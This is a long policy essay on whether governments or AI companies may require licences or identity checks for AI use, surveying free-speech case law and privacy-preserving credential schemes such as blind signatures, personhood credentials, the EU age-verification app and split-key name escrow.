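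Ohio banned anonymous campaign literature and fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for leaflets against a school tax, some of which she had signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that such a limit on political speech must be narrowly drawn to serve an overriding state interest. It struck down Ohio's rule, noting that the state already had specific laws against false statements in campaigns. The Court left open whether a narrower identification requirement might be lawful.

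The case that most resembles a universal identity check concerned Stratton, Ohio, a village of 278 residents. Anyone who wanted to promote a cause door to door first had to get a permit from the mayor's office. The permit was free and no refusal was on record, so in practice the system was closer to registration than to licensing. The Supreme Court struck it down by eight votes to one in *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society of New York v. Village of Stratton* (2002). The Court reasoned that applicants lost their anonymity, because their forms were open to the public, and that some people would rather stay silent than ask an official for permission to speak. It also objected that a resident who decided on a Saturday to urge a neighbour to vote against the mayor would first have needed the mayor's permission.

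Stratton said that the permit protected residents from crime. The Court answered that a burglar could avoid needing a permit by asking for directions instead of promoting a cause, or could register under a false name, because nobody checked. Checking passports would have prevented the use of false names, but it would also have made the loss of anonymity worse. The Court suggested that a permit limited to selling goods and collecting money might have been acceptable.

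The Supreme Court was more willing to accept a check in 2025, when it upheld a Texas age-verification law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, by six votes to three according to SCOTUSblog. The law requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors (Sidley, *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*). The Court's main reason, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*, was that the law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults". The Court therefore asked whether the law served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. This was a less demanding test than the one the Court had applied to a similar federal law in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification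 Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025).

*Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*, from the American free speech group FIRE, criticises the decision for breaking with earlier rulings in a way that seemed designed to reach a particular result. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, wanted the stricter test but thought the Texas law might pass it. Supporters of AI identity checks can now cite a case in which the Court allowed a state to make adults prove their age before viewing material online. However, the majority relied on the state's power to keep adult content from children, which requires knowing who is a child, and no comparable group lacks the right to ask a chatbot about history or tax.

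### Code as speech

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials said he needed an arms export licence. Under later Commerce Department rules, he could print the program in a book but needed a licence to put the same text on a disk or website that foreigners could reach. The department could refuse a licence if the export was not "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". It had ninety days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. No court could review the outcome.

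A federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that this was a prior restraint. The panel treated source code as expression because programmers read and discuss it, and found that the rules failed the tests from both the newspaper-box and the film cases. The panel's opinion is not a precedent, though it is often cited as one, because the full court withdrew it that September so that more judges could hear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the government relaxed its rules on publicly available code in January 2000, before the case could be reheard.

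A second appeals court took a narrower view of code. New Jersey makes it a crime to give anyone in the state files for 3D-printing a gun, unless the recipient is a licensed or registered manufacturer. This is one of the closest American parallels to a law that would allow only licensed people to receive a dangerous digital tool. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The company that published the files lost because it had not described them well enough for the judges to tell whether they were purely functional. The court did not decide whether the state could restrict expressive files in the same way. Everytown Law, which campaigns for gun control, welcomed the result as common sense in *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds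 No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026).

Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026), the losing side, petitioned the Supreme Court in August, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about when code counts as speech. If other courts adopt the Third Circuit's test, a model's weights may receive little protection, since they are billions of numbers that nobody reads. But a user of a hosted model receives its answers, usually in ordinary prose, and not its weights. A working program for breaking into a server falls between weights and prose, because researchers study such programs while criminals just run them.

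### European and United Nations rules

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows states to license "broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises". Early broadcasters had to share a few frequencies, but in *Informationsverein Lentia v. Austria* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this scarcity no longer justified Austria's state broadcasting monopoly. The licensing exception does not mention the press, and extending it to users of AI would be difficult because it covers enterprises, not their audiences.

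Any other restriction must have a clear basis in law, pursue a listed aim such as public safety, and be necessary in a democratic society. Poland failed the first test in *Gawęda v. Poland* (2002). Its courts had refused to register two periodicals because they thought the titles gave a false picture of reality, and the law had not made clear that they could refuse on that ground.

The same court has been more tolerant of identity checks. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), it upheld a duty on telephone companies to record who buys prepaid SIM cards. It decided the case under the right to privacy and considered the interference limited, because the record held the customer's name, address and date of birth but nothing about whom they called. A government that wanted to require real names on chatbot accounts would cite this ruling, and its opponents would answer that those accounts also contain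 the users' conversations.

The UN Human Rights Committee oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects expression in Article 19. The committee's General Comment 34 (2011) allows restrictions only if they are necessary and proportionate, and says that laws must not give officials unfettered discretion. It rejects general systems for registering or licensing journalists, and says that broadcasting licences must depend on clear and objective criteria. The committee had already applied Article 19 to a requirement similar to an imprint in *Laptsevich v. Belarus* (2000). Belarus had fined a man for leaflets that lacked publication details and a registration number, and did not explain why a print run of 200 required them.

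In a 2015 report on encryption and anonymity, David Kaye, then the UN's investigator on freedom of expression, advised states not to require identification to use online services and opposed compulsory SIM registration. He also relied on the right to hold opinions, which, unlike the right to express them, has no exceptions in Article 19. People now form opinions partly by searching and reading online, so watching them do it may interfere with the opinions themselves. This argument fits private questions to a chatbot better than public posts. Kaye's advice does not bind governments, however, and a court can disagree with it, as the German SIM ruling shows.

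### A printing press or a store of explosives

The American legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment protects most of what AI models write, because people have a right to receive information and to use software when composing their own speech. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made a political version of the argument the same year in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He compared AI with writing and printing, which rulers had also wanted to reserve for people they trusted, and proposed regulating harmful uses instead of access. If a general model is a tool for reading and writing, requiring a licence to use it is a prior restraint.

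American courts have not been convinced by the kind of argument a government might make for licensing, that someone without a licence may still write with a pen. They protected newspaper boxes on the pavement, even though newspapers could sell copies without them. In 1983 the Supreme Court also struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink, although the tax did not stop anybody from publishing.

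Supporters of tighter control base their case on what a model can help someone do. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has compared publishing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has warned that releasing a pandemic virus could kill more people than a nuclear weapon. The United States restricts access to pathogens and explosives, and few people call these rules censorship. Laboratories must register with the government before they handle the most dangerous pathogens, and the FBI checks their staff. Almost everyone who buys explosives needs a federal licence or permit.

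Explosives licences apply to materials. American law leaves most information about explosives unrestricted, and teaching bomb-making is a crime only if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the pupil intends to use it for one. A chatbot's description of a virus is closer to a bomb-making lesson than to the virus itself. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network on a user's instructions is closer to an explosive, because it does the damage itself, without anyone having to read its output and act on it. The comparison with explosives therefore works better for hacking agents than for biology questions, even though a pandemic would be worse than most cyberattacks.

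Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that licensing can work. In a 2023 essay on licences for developers, they argued that because capable models keep getting cheaper to build, a licensing authority would have to control more and more people, and would need intrusive surveillance to find those who ignored it. They also feared that licensing would leave a few companies in charge, with many products sharing the same weaknesses. In a later essay they pointed out that a request for a persuasive email does not show a model whether the user is an advertiser or a fraudster. They would put most of the effort into defences elsewhere, such as email filters.

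OpenAI's identity checks for security researchers are a partial reply, since they try to establish who is asking, and an employer or a record of published research is some evidence of what the applicant intends. The argument about falling costs is harder to answer. Because open models are only months behind, a licence for hacking work could at best protect a temporary lead. That may justify a short-lived control on one function, but is a poor reason for a permanent register of everybody who uses AI.

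### When a company does the refusing

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. OpenAI can turn down an applicant without giving a reason, which the mayor of Lakewood could not do. Customers have to rely on their contract or on consumer and data protection law, or switch to a competitor.

A different rule applies if officials are behind the refusal. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had written to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for the young, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about those titles. No law banned the books, but the Supreme Court found that the distributors had not acted freely and held that the system was an unlawful prior restraint. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously confirmed that a regulator may not coerce companies into punishing speech on the government's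 behalf, though officials may still try to persuade them.

A user who suspects such pressure has to prove it. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people whose social media posts had been removed sued federal officials for pressuring the platforms. The Court dismissed the case because they had not shown that a particular official was responsible for a particular removal, or probably would be for a future one. A business left out of the first release of GPT-5.6 would face the same obstacle. It would need evidence that the administration had forced OpenAI to limit access and that OpenAI would otherwise have included the business. The government has not published its framework, and OpenAI has little reason to help someone sue the officials who approve its releases. A formal licensing statute would openly restrict more people, but it would also identify an official or agency they could sue.

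### Three licences

**All chatbot use.** An American court would probably strike down a law that required every chatbot company to verify its users' names. Most users would be reading and writing lawfully, as most of Stratton's canvassers were, and the law would end their anonymity to find a few criminals. The government's best reply is that the names would go to a company rather than into a public file at the mayor's office, but police can obtain them from the company. An age check for sexual conversations would have a much better chance after the Texas case. In Europe, the outcome for a name requirement is less certain because of the SIM card ruling, although a court there might share the South Korean judges' view that a state can trace offenders without identifying everyone.

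A government that required a licence to use a model that finds software flaws could point to a specific danger and a small group of applicants. The requirement would be easier to defend if it covered only that function and not ordinary programming help. The law would have to list the permitted reasons for refusal, such as a conviction for computer crime or a false identity. OpenAI's criterion of being able to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly would be too vague for a public official, who could use it to exclude a researcher known for embarrassing government agencies. Applicants would also need written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal to a judge.

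The deadline for deciding on a licence would matter as much as the standard for granting one. Closed models are six or seven months ahead of open ones in hacking, and a defender could wait about half that time for an answer if officials had the ninety days allowed under the old encryption rules. If officials looked only at the applicant, a court might not require the full procedure that film censors must follow. If they also read the applicant's planned research and decided which projects deserved help, they would be judging content, and the full procedure would probably apply.

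A duty to report every very large purchase of compute would resemble a general law such as a building code, because buyers can also use the chips to forecast the weather or test drugs. The Supreme Court said in the Lakewood case that such a law "is rarely effective as a means of censorship". The duty would also take away little anonymity, since a company that rents 29,000 chips for $139 million has already told its supplier who it is. A rule that applied only to developers of language models would be easier to challenge, because it would single out the makers of a tool for expression, as Minnesota's tax singled out users of paper and ink.

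A power to cut off customers would need more safeguards than a duty to report them. The Court recognised that officials could abuse even building permits, for example when an unpopular newspaper wants to build a new plant, but it would not intervene until the newspaper alleged actual misuse. An AI developer that had quarrelled with the government would be in the same position if officials held up its order for chips, and it could lose months of training time before a judge heard the case.

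## Proving eligibility without giving a name

A service can check that somebody is entitled to use it without learning who they are. One organisation examines the person's documents and signs a token, and the service accepts the token without seeing a name. An AI company could use such tokens to confirm that a user is an adult, an accredited researcher or a person without an existing account. Some companies now ask for a passport and a selfie, which disclose much more.

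### Signing without looking

Chaum (1983), in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, proposed a way for a bank to issue digital money without seeing where its customers spent it. He compared the method to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The customer seals a slip of paper inside, and the bank signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip without the bank seeing what is on it.

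The digital version uses multiplication instead of an envelope. In this toy example, every result is the remainder after division by 33. The issuer publishes this modulus, 33, and a public exponent, 3, but keeps a private exponent, 7, secret. Raising a number to the third power and then raising the result to the seventh gives back the original number. The user has the token 4 and chooses 2 as the disguise factor.

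| Step | Who does it | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise the token | User | 4 × 2³ | 32 |
| Check identity and sign | Issuer | 32⁷ | 32 |
| Remove the disguise | User | 32 ÷ 2 | 16 |
| Verify the signature | Service | 16³ | 4 |

The issuer checks the user's passport and signs 32 by raising it to the seventh power. The result is 32 again, because 32 is one less than the modulus, 33, and so behaves like −1. Signing also turns the disguise from 2³ into 2, so the user divides by 2 and gets 16, the issuer's signature on the token. The user then gives the service the token, 4, and the signature, 16. The service cubes 16 to get 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. This matches the token, so the signature is genuine.

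The issuer saw only the number 32, which could have been 4 disguised with 2, 17 disguised with 4, or 19 disguised with 5. If the service later shows the issuer the token 4, the issuer can't tell which applicant it belongs to, however powerful its computers are.

Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private exponent, so real keys use moduli of more than 600 digits. Real tokens also need a special format, because otherwise a cheat could make up a signature, such as 5, cube it modulo 33 to get 26, and present 26 as a signed token. In *Security of Blind Digital Signatures*, Juels, Luby and Ostrovsky gave the first proof from general assumptions about hard calculations that a scheme can be both blind and secure against forgery.

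An issuer that signs tokens without seeing their contents can't check what each one is supposed to prove. It therefore needs a separate signing key for each fact, perhaps one to show that the holder is an adult and another to show that the holder is a biologist whose institution supervises their work.

### From a token to a credential

Users can copy a digital token as easily as any other file. A service can keep a list of the tokens it has accepted and refuse repeats, but a shop without an internet connection can't check one. In *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, Chaum, Fiat and Naor dealt with this by storing the customer's identity in each coin as many pairs of halves. Both halves of a pair together reveal the identity, but one half alone reveals nothing. At each payment, the shop chooses at random which half of every pair the customer must show. A customer who spends the coin at two shops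 stays anonymous only if both shops choose the same half of every pair. With 20 pairs, the chance of that is about one in a million.

A person may legitimately hold accounts with two AI companies, so a scheme for accounts should expose reuse only within the same company. The user's device can make a different tag for each company by combining a secret number with the company's own number. Suppose the secret is 6, and the tag is the remainder when the company's number, raised to the power of 6, is divided by 23. A company whose number is 5 receives the tag 8, and one whose number is 7 receives the tag 4. If the user tries to open another account with the first company, the tag is 8 again and the company can refuse. The two companies can't tell that 8 and 4 belong to the same person without finding the secret, which is infeasible with numbers of realistic size.

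The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the tag comes from a secret the issuer has certified. The proof lets the service verify this without revealing anything else. Unlike a coin, which works only once, this credential is reusable. To allow three accounts per person, the scheme can add a counter from 1 to 3 to the tag's calculation, so that a fourth account would repeat an earlier tag.

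Issuers also need to cancel credentials, for example when a researcher loses an accreditation or someone's phone is stolen. This is difficult if the issuer has no record of which credential belongs to whom. The simplest solution is to make credentials expire quickly. If they last a month, a researcher who loses an accreditation keeps access for a month at most. But if lost credentials are too easy to replace, people can pretend to have lost one and end up with two.

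A credential hides the user's name, but other information may still reveal it. A service may recognise people from their card payments, internet addresses or conversations, as reporters recognised an AOL customer from her searches. If someone collects a credential at 14:02 and opens an account at 14:03, an issuer and a service that compare their logs can guess who it was. If only six people in a country are accredited to work on a particular virus, proving membership of that group also comes close to identifying the user.

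### Personhood credentials

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. They worried that AI systems would soon pass for people online and that websites would respond by demanding identity documents from everyone. Under their definition, each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and nobody can trace its use or connect the holder's accounts on different services, even if the issuer and the services work together.

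A government could, for example, offer a credential to everyone with a tax number. It would record which numbers had been used to get a credential, but not which credential each person received. Other issuers might scan irises or fingerprints, or ask existing members to vouch for new ones. Vouching is the weakest of these at preventing duplicates, because a person with two separate circles of friends might get two credentials.

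Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single one can exclude a person from the internet. This weakens the limit on accounts, but only by a known amount. If an AI company accepted five issuers and allowed one account per credential, each person could have five. The operators of the 24,000 fraudulent Claude accounts would then have needed at least 4,800 people. A tag could also have let OpenAI recognise the Tumbler Ridge killer when she opened a second account after her ban, unless she had used a credential from another issuer.

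The proposal's 32 authors disagree about whether to rely on documents, biometrics or vouching. They concede that readers may distrust people who choose not to verify themselves, and that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Some of them worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID, a scheme based on iris scans. They disclose this and say they are not endorsing any particular system.

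In TechRadar's *The EU's age verification app has a privacy problem*, Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven in Belgium, warns that a system like the EU's age-verification app could exclude refugees and migrants who lack documents, and could eventually help governments unmask anonymous critics. Both objections also apply to personhood credentials if governments issue them based on identity documents.

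### The EU's age app and wallet

The European Commission's app scans an identity document and stores the data on the user's phone. The user scans a QR code on a website, and the app sends back proof of age without a name. The Commission announced on 15 April 2026 that the app was technically ready. Two weeks later, *Commission urges fast rollout of age verification app* (European Commission, 2026) asked member states to make it available by the end of the year. *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification* (Future of Privacy Forum) notes that this recommendation is not binding. In September the Commission proposed banning children under 13 from social media. Enforcement would rely on the app, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *To Enforce Its Proposed Social Media Ban for 450 Million Pre-Teens* (2026).

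Paul Moore, a security consultant, said he found a serious flaw in the app in less than two minutes. The app left photographs and biometric data unencrypted on the phone. The Commission released a corrected version on 17 April, which Moore bypassed within a week. Another security researcher, Baptiste Robert, confirmed many of the problems and said an intruder could skip the app's PIN or fingerprint check, according to a Politico report reposted on longform.social.

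Programmers can fix faults like these, but the two browser extensions that Moore built in July suggest a more basic problem. TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity* explains that one imitated the app but left out the document check. The other forwarded the website's QR code to a phone elsewhere, which returned a genuine proof within seconds. Moore expects both methods to survive any further protections. An issuer that inspected the document itself should be able to stop the imitation app, but the relay is much harder to prevent because the proof is genuine. The app is designed to hide whose phone supplied the proof, so the website can't tell that it came from another person's.

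A Commission spokesperson replied that the app was meant to prevent unintended exposure to unsuitable material, and that the Commission also relied on parents. By that standard, the app can be useful even if determined teenagers get round it. It would be less useful against someone who wants to misuse a hacking model and is willing to pay for a borrowed proof.

Tags would limit the relay because a website could detect that the same adult had answered for 500 visitors. But the website could also link all of that adult's own visits, which people who browse pornography without an account would probably dislike. An AI company already links a customer's requests through the account, so a tag used once at sign-up would reduce the customer's privacy only slightly.

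The app's anonymity depends partly on how each country implements it. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called it "completely anonymous". But Babenhauserheide (2026), in *Technical issues with Age Attestation that make it a bad idea*, found that the app's specification recommended zero-knowledge proofs without requiring them and postponed revocation. Instead, users would receive single-use proofs and renew them every three months.

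The EU's digital identity wallet, a planned phone app for identity cards, driving licences and other documents, also relies on batches of single-use credentials. Websites see a different signature each time, so they can't use it to recognise a returning visitor. According to slides from HPI, a German computing institute, a malicious issuer could still link the signatures. A blind signature would prevent this, because the issuer never sees the finished token.

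EU member states had to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, but only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official who said that practically no country would meet the deadline. The Commission was still working on the certification requirements, which may explain why the official did not count the three existing wallets.

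### Borrowed credentials and powerful issuers

The relay attack is a fast way to lend a credential. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if lending is easy, with people paid to pass checks on behalf of bots. Tying the credential to something its holder would not want to share, such as the key to a bank account, discourages people from handing it over, but not from approving strangers' requests on their own phones for a fee. Limiting each person to one account per service makes this less profitable, because each helper can sell access to a particular service only once.

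Issuers would gain a great deal of power. A dishonest one could invent people and sign credentials for them, and services would struggle to notice because they can't see who the holders are. An issuer could also refuse applicants, and people with no alternative would lose access to every service that required its credential. Phone makers could gain power too. In *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a discussion on the age app's code repository, an objector urged the developers to drop a plan for Google and Apple to verify the phone and the app. Anyone whose phone failed those companies' tests might be unable to prove their age.

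Better cryptography prevents a thief who steals the issuer's files from using them to find out what people asked a chatbot. It does not help people who have no documents, and it does not remove the original identity check. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) stresses that this check remains a target for thieves.

The main drawback of anonymity is that the police can't use the credential to find an offender. A service can ban a tag, which prevents further harm through that account, but it has no name to give to investigators. If users had held anonymous credentials in the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI could have told the police about the messages but might not have known who wrote them. Investigators would have had to rely on payment records, internet addresses or clues in the messages.

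### A name in a sealed envelope

One compromise is to attach an encrypted name to each account. A zero-knowledge proof can show the service that the encrypted text contains the name the issuer verified, so the user can't encrypt a false one. The service can't read the name. Several independent parties hold shares of the key, and they decrypt the name only if a court orders it.

A designer can use a straight line to divide a key among three keyholders. If the key is 5, the line could start at 5 and rise by 3 at each step. The keyholders receive the next three points, 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them can draw the line and follow it back to 5. One keyholder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line from any possible starting point could pass through that keyholder's point. Real systems use remainder arithmetic for this too, and let each keyholder do their part of unlocking a message separately.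 Nobody then has to assemble the whole key, which could be reused in every later case.

Requiring more keyholders to agree before a name is revealed makes abuse harder but accidental loss of access more likely. Suppose there are three keyholders, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming corrupt over ten years. If any two can reveal a name, the chance that enough of them become corrupt is about 0.7%. If all three must agree, it falls to about 0.01%. But if each also has an independent 5% chance of losing its share of the key, requiring all three creates a 14% chance that no name can ever be revealed.

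The critics mainly object that the risks are not independent. If a court, a ministry and a data protection authority in one country hold the shares, a new government could replace the heads of all three or pass a law ordering them to cooperate. Keyholders in different countries would be harder to control, but they would be slower and might refuse a justified request because their laws differ.

The United States tried a divided key for telephone calls in 1993. The government's Clipper chip would encrypt calls, and two federal agencies would each hold half of the key to each chip. Both agencies belonged to the executive branch, so critics doubted that they would restrain each other. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption but block police access, because the chip protected the access data with a checksum with only 65,536 possible values. Few customers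 wanted the chip, and the government abandoned it.

A system for opening secrets can also be used without a court's approval. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the lawful wiretapping function in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Dividing the keys among organisations would make such an attack harder, since intruders would have to break into several of them, but it would not protect against a judge who approves every request.

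Two further rules would reduce the damage from misuse. The keyholders could publish how many names they open, so that outsiders would notice if ten a year became ten thousand. The service could also delete sealed names after a fixed period, such as six months. A later government could then open only recent names, but the police would lose the chance to solve older crimes.

Even when the name behind a credential is properly revealed, it may be the wrong one. If an attacker paid a stranger $20 to use the stranger's credential, the court order would lead to the stranger. Police could ask who had paid, as they might after tracing a SIM card registered in somebody else's name, but a careful attacker would have made the deal anonymously.
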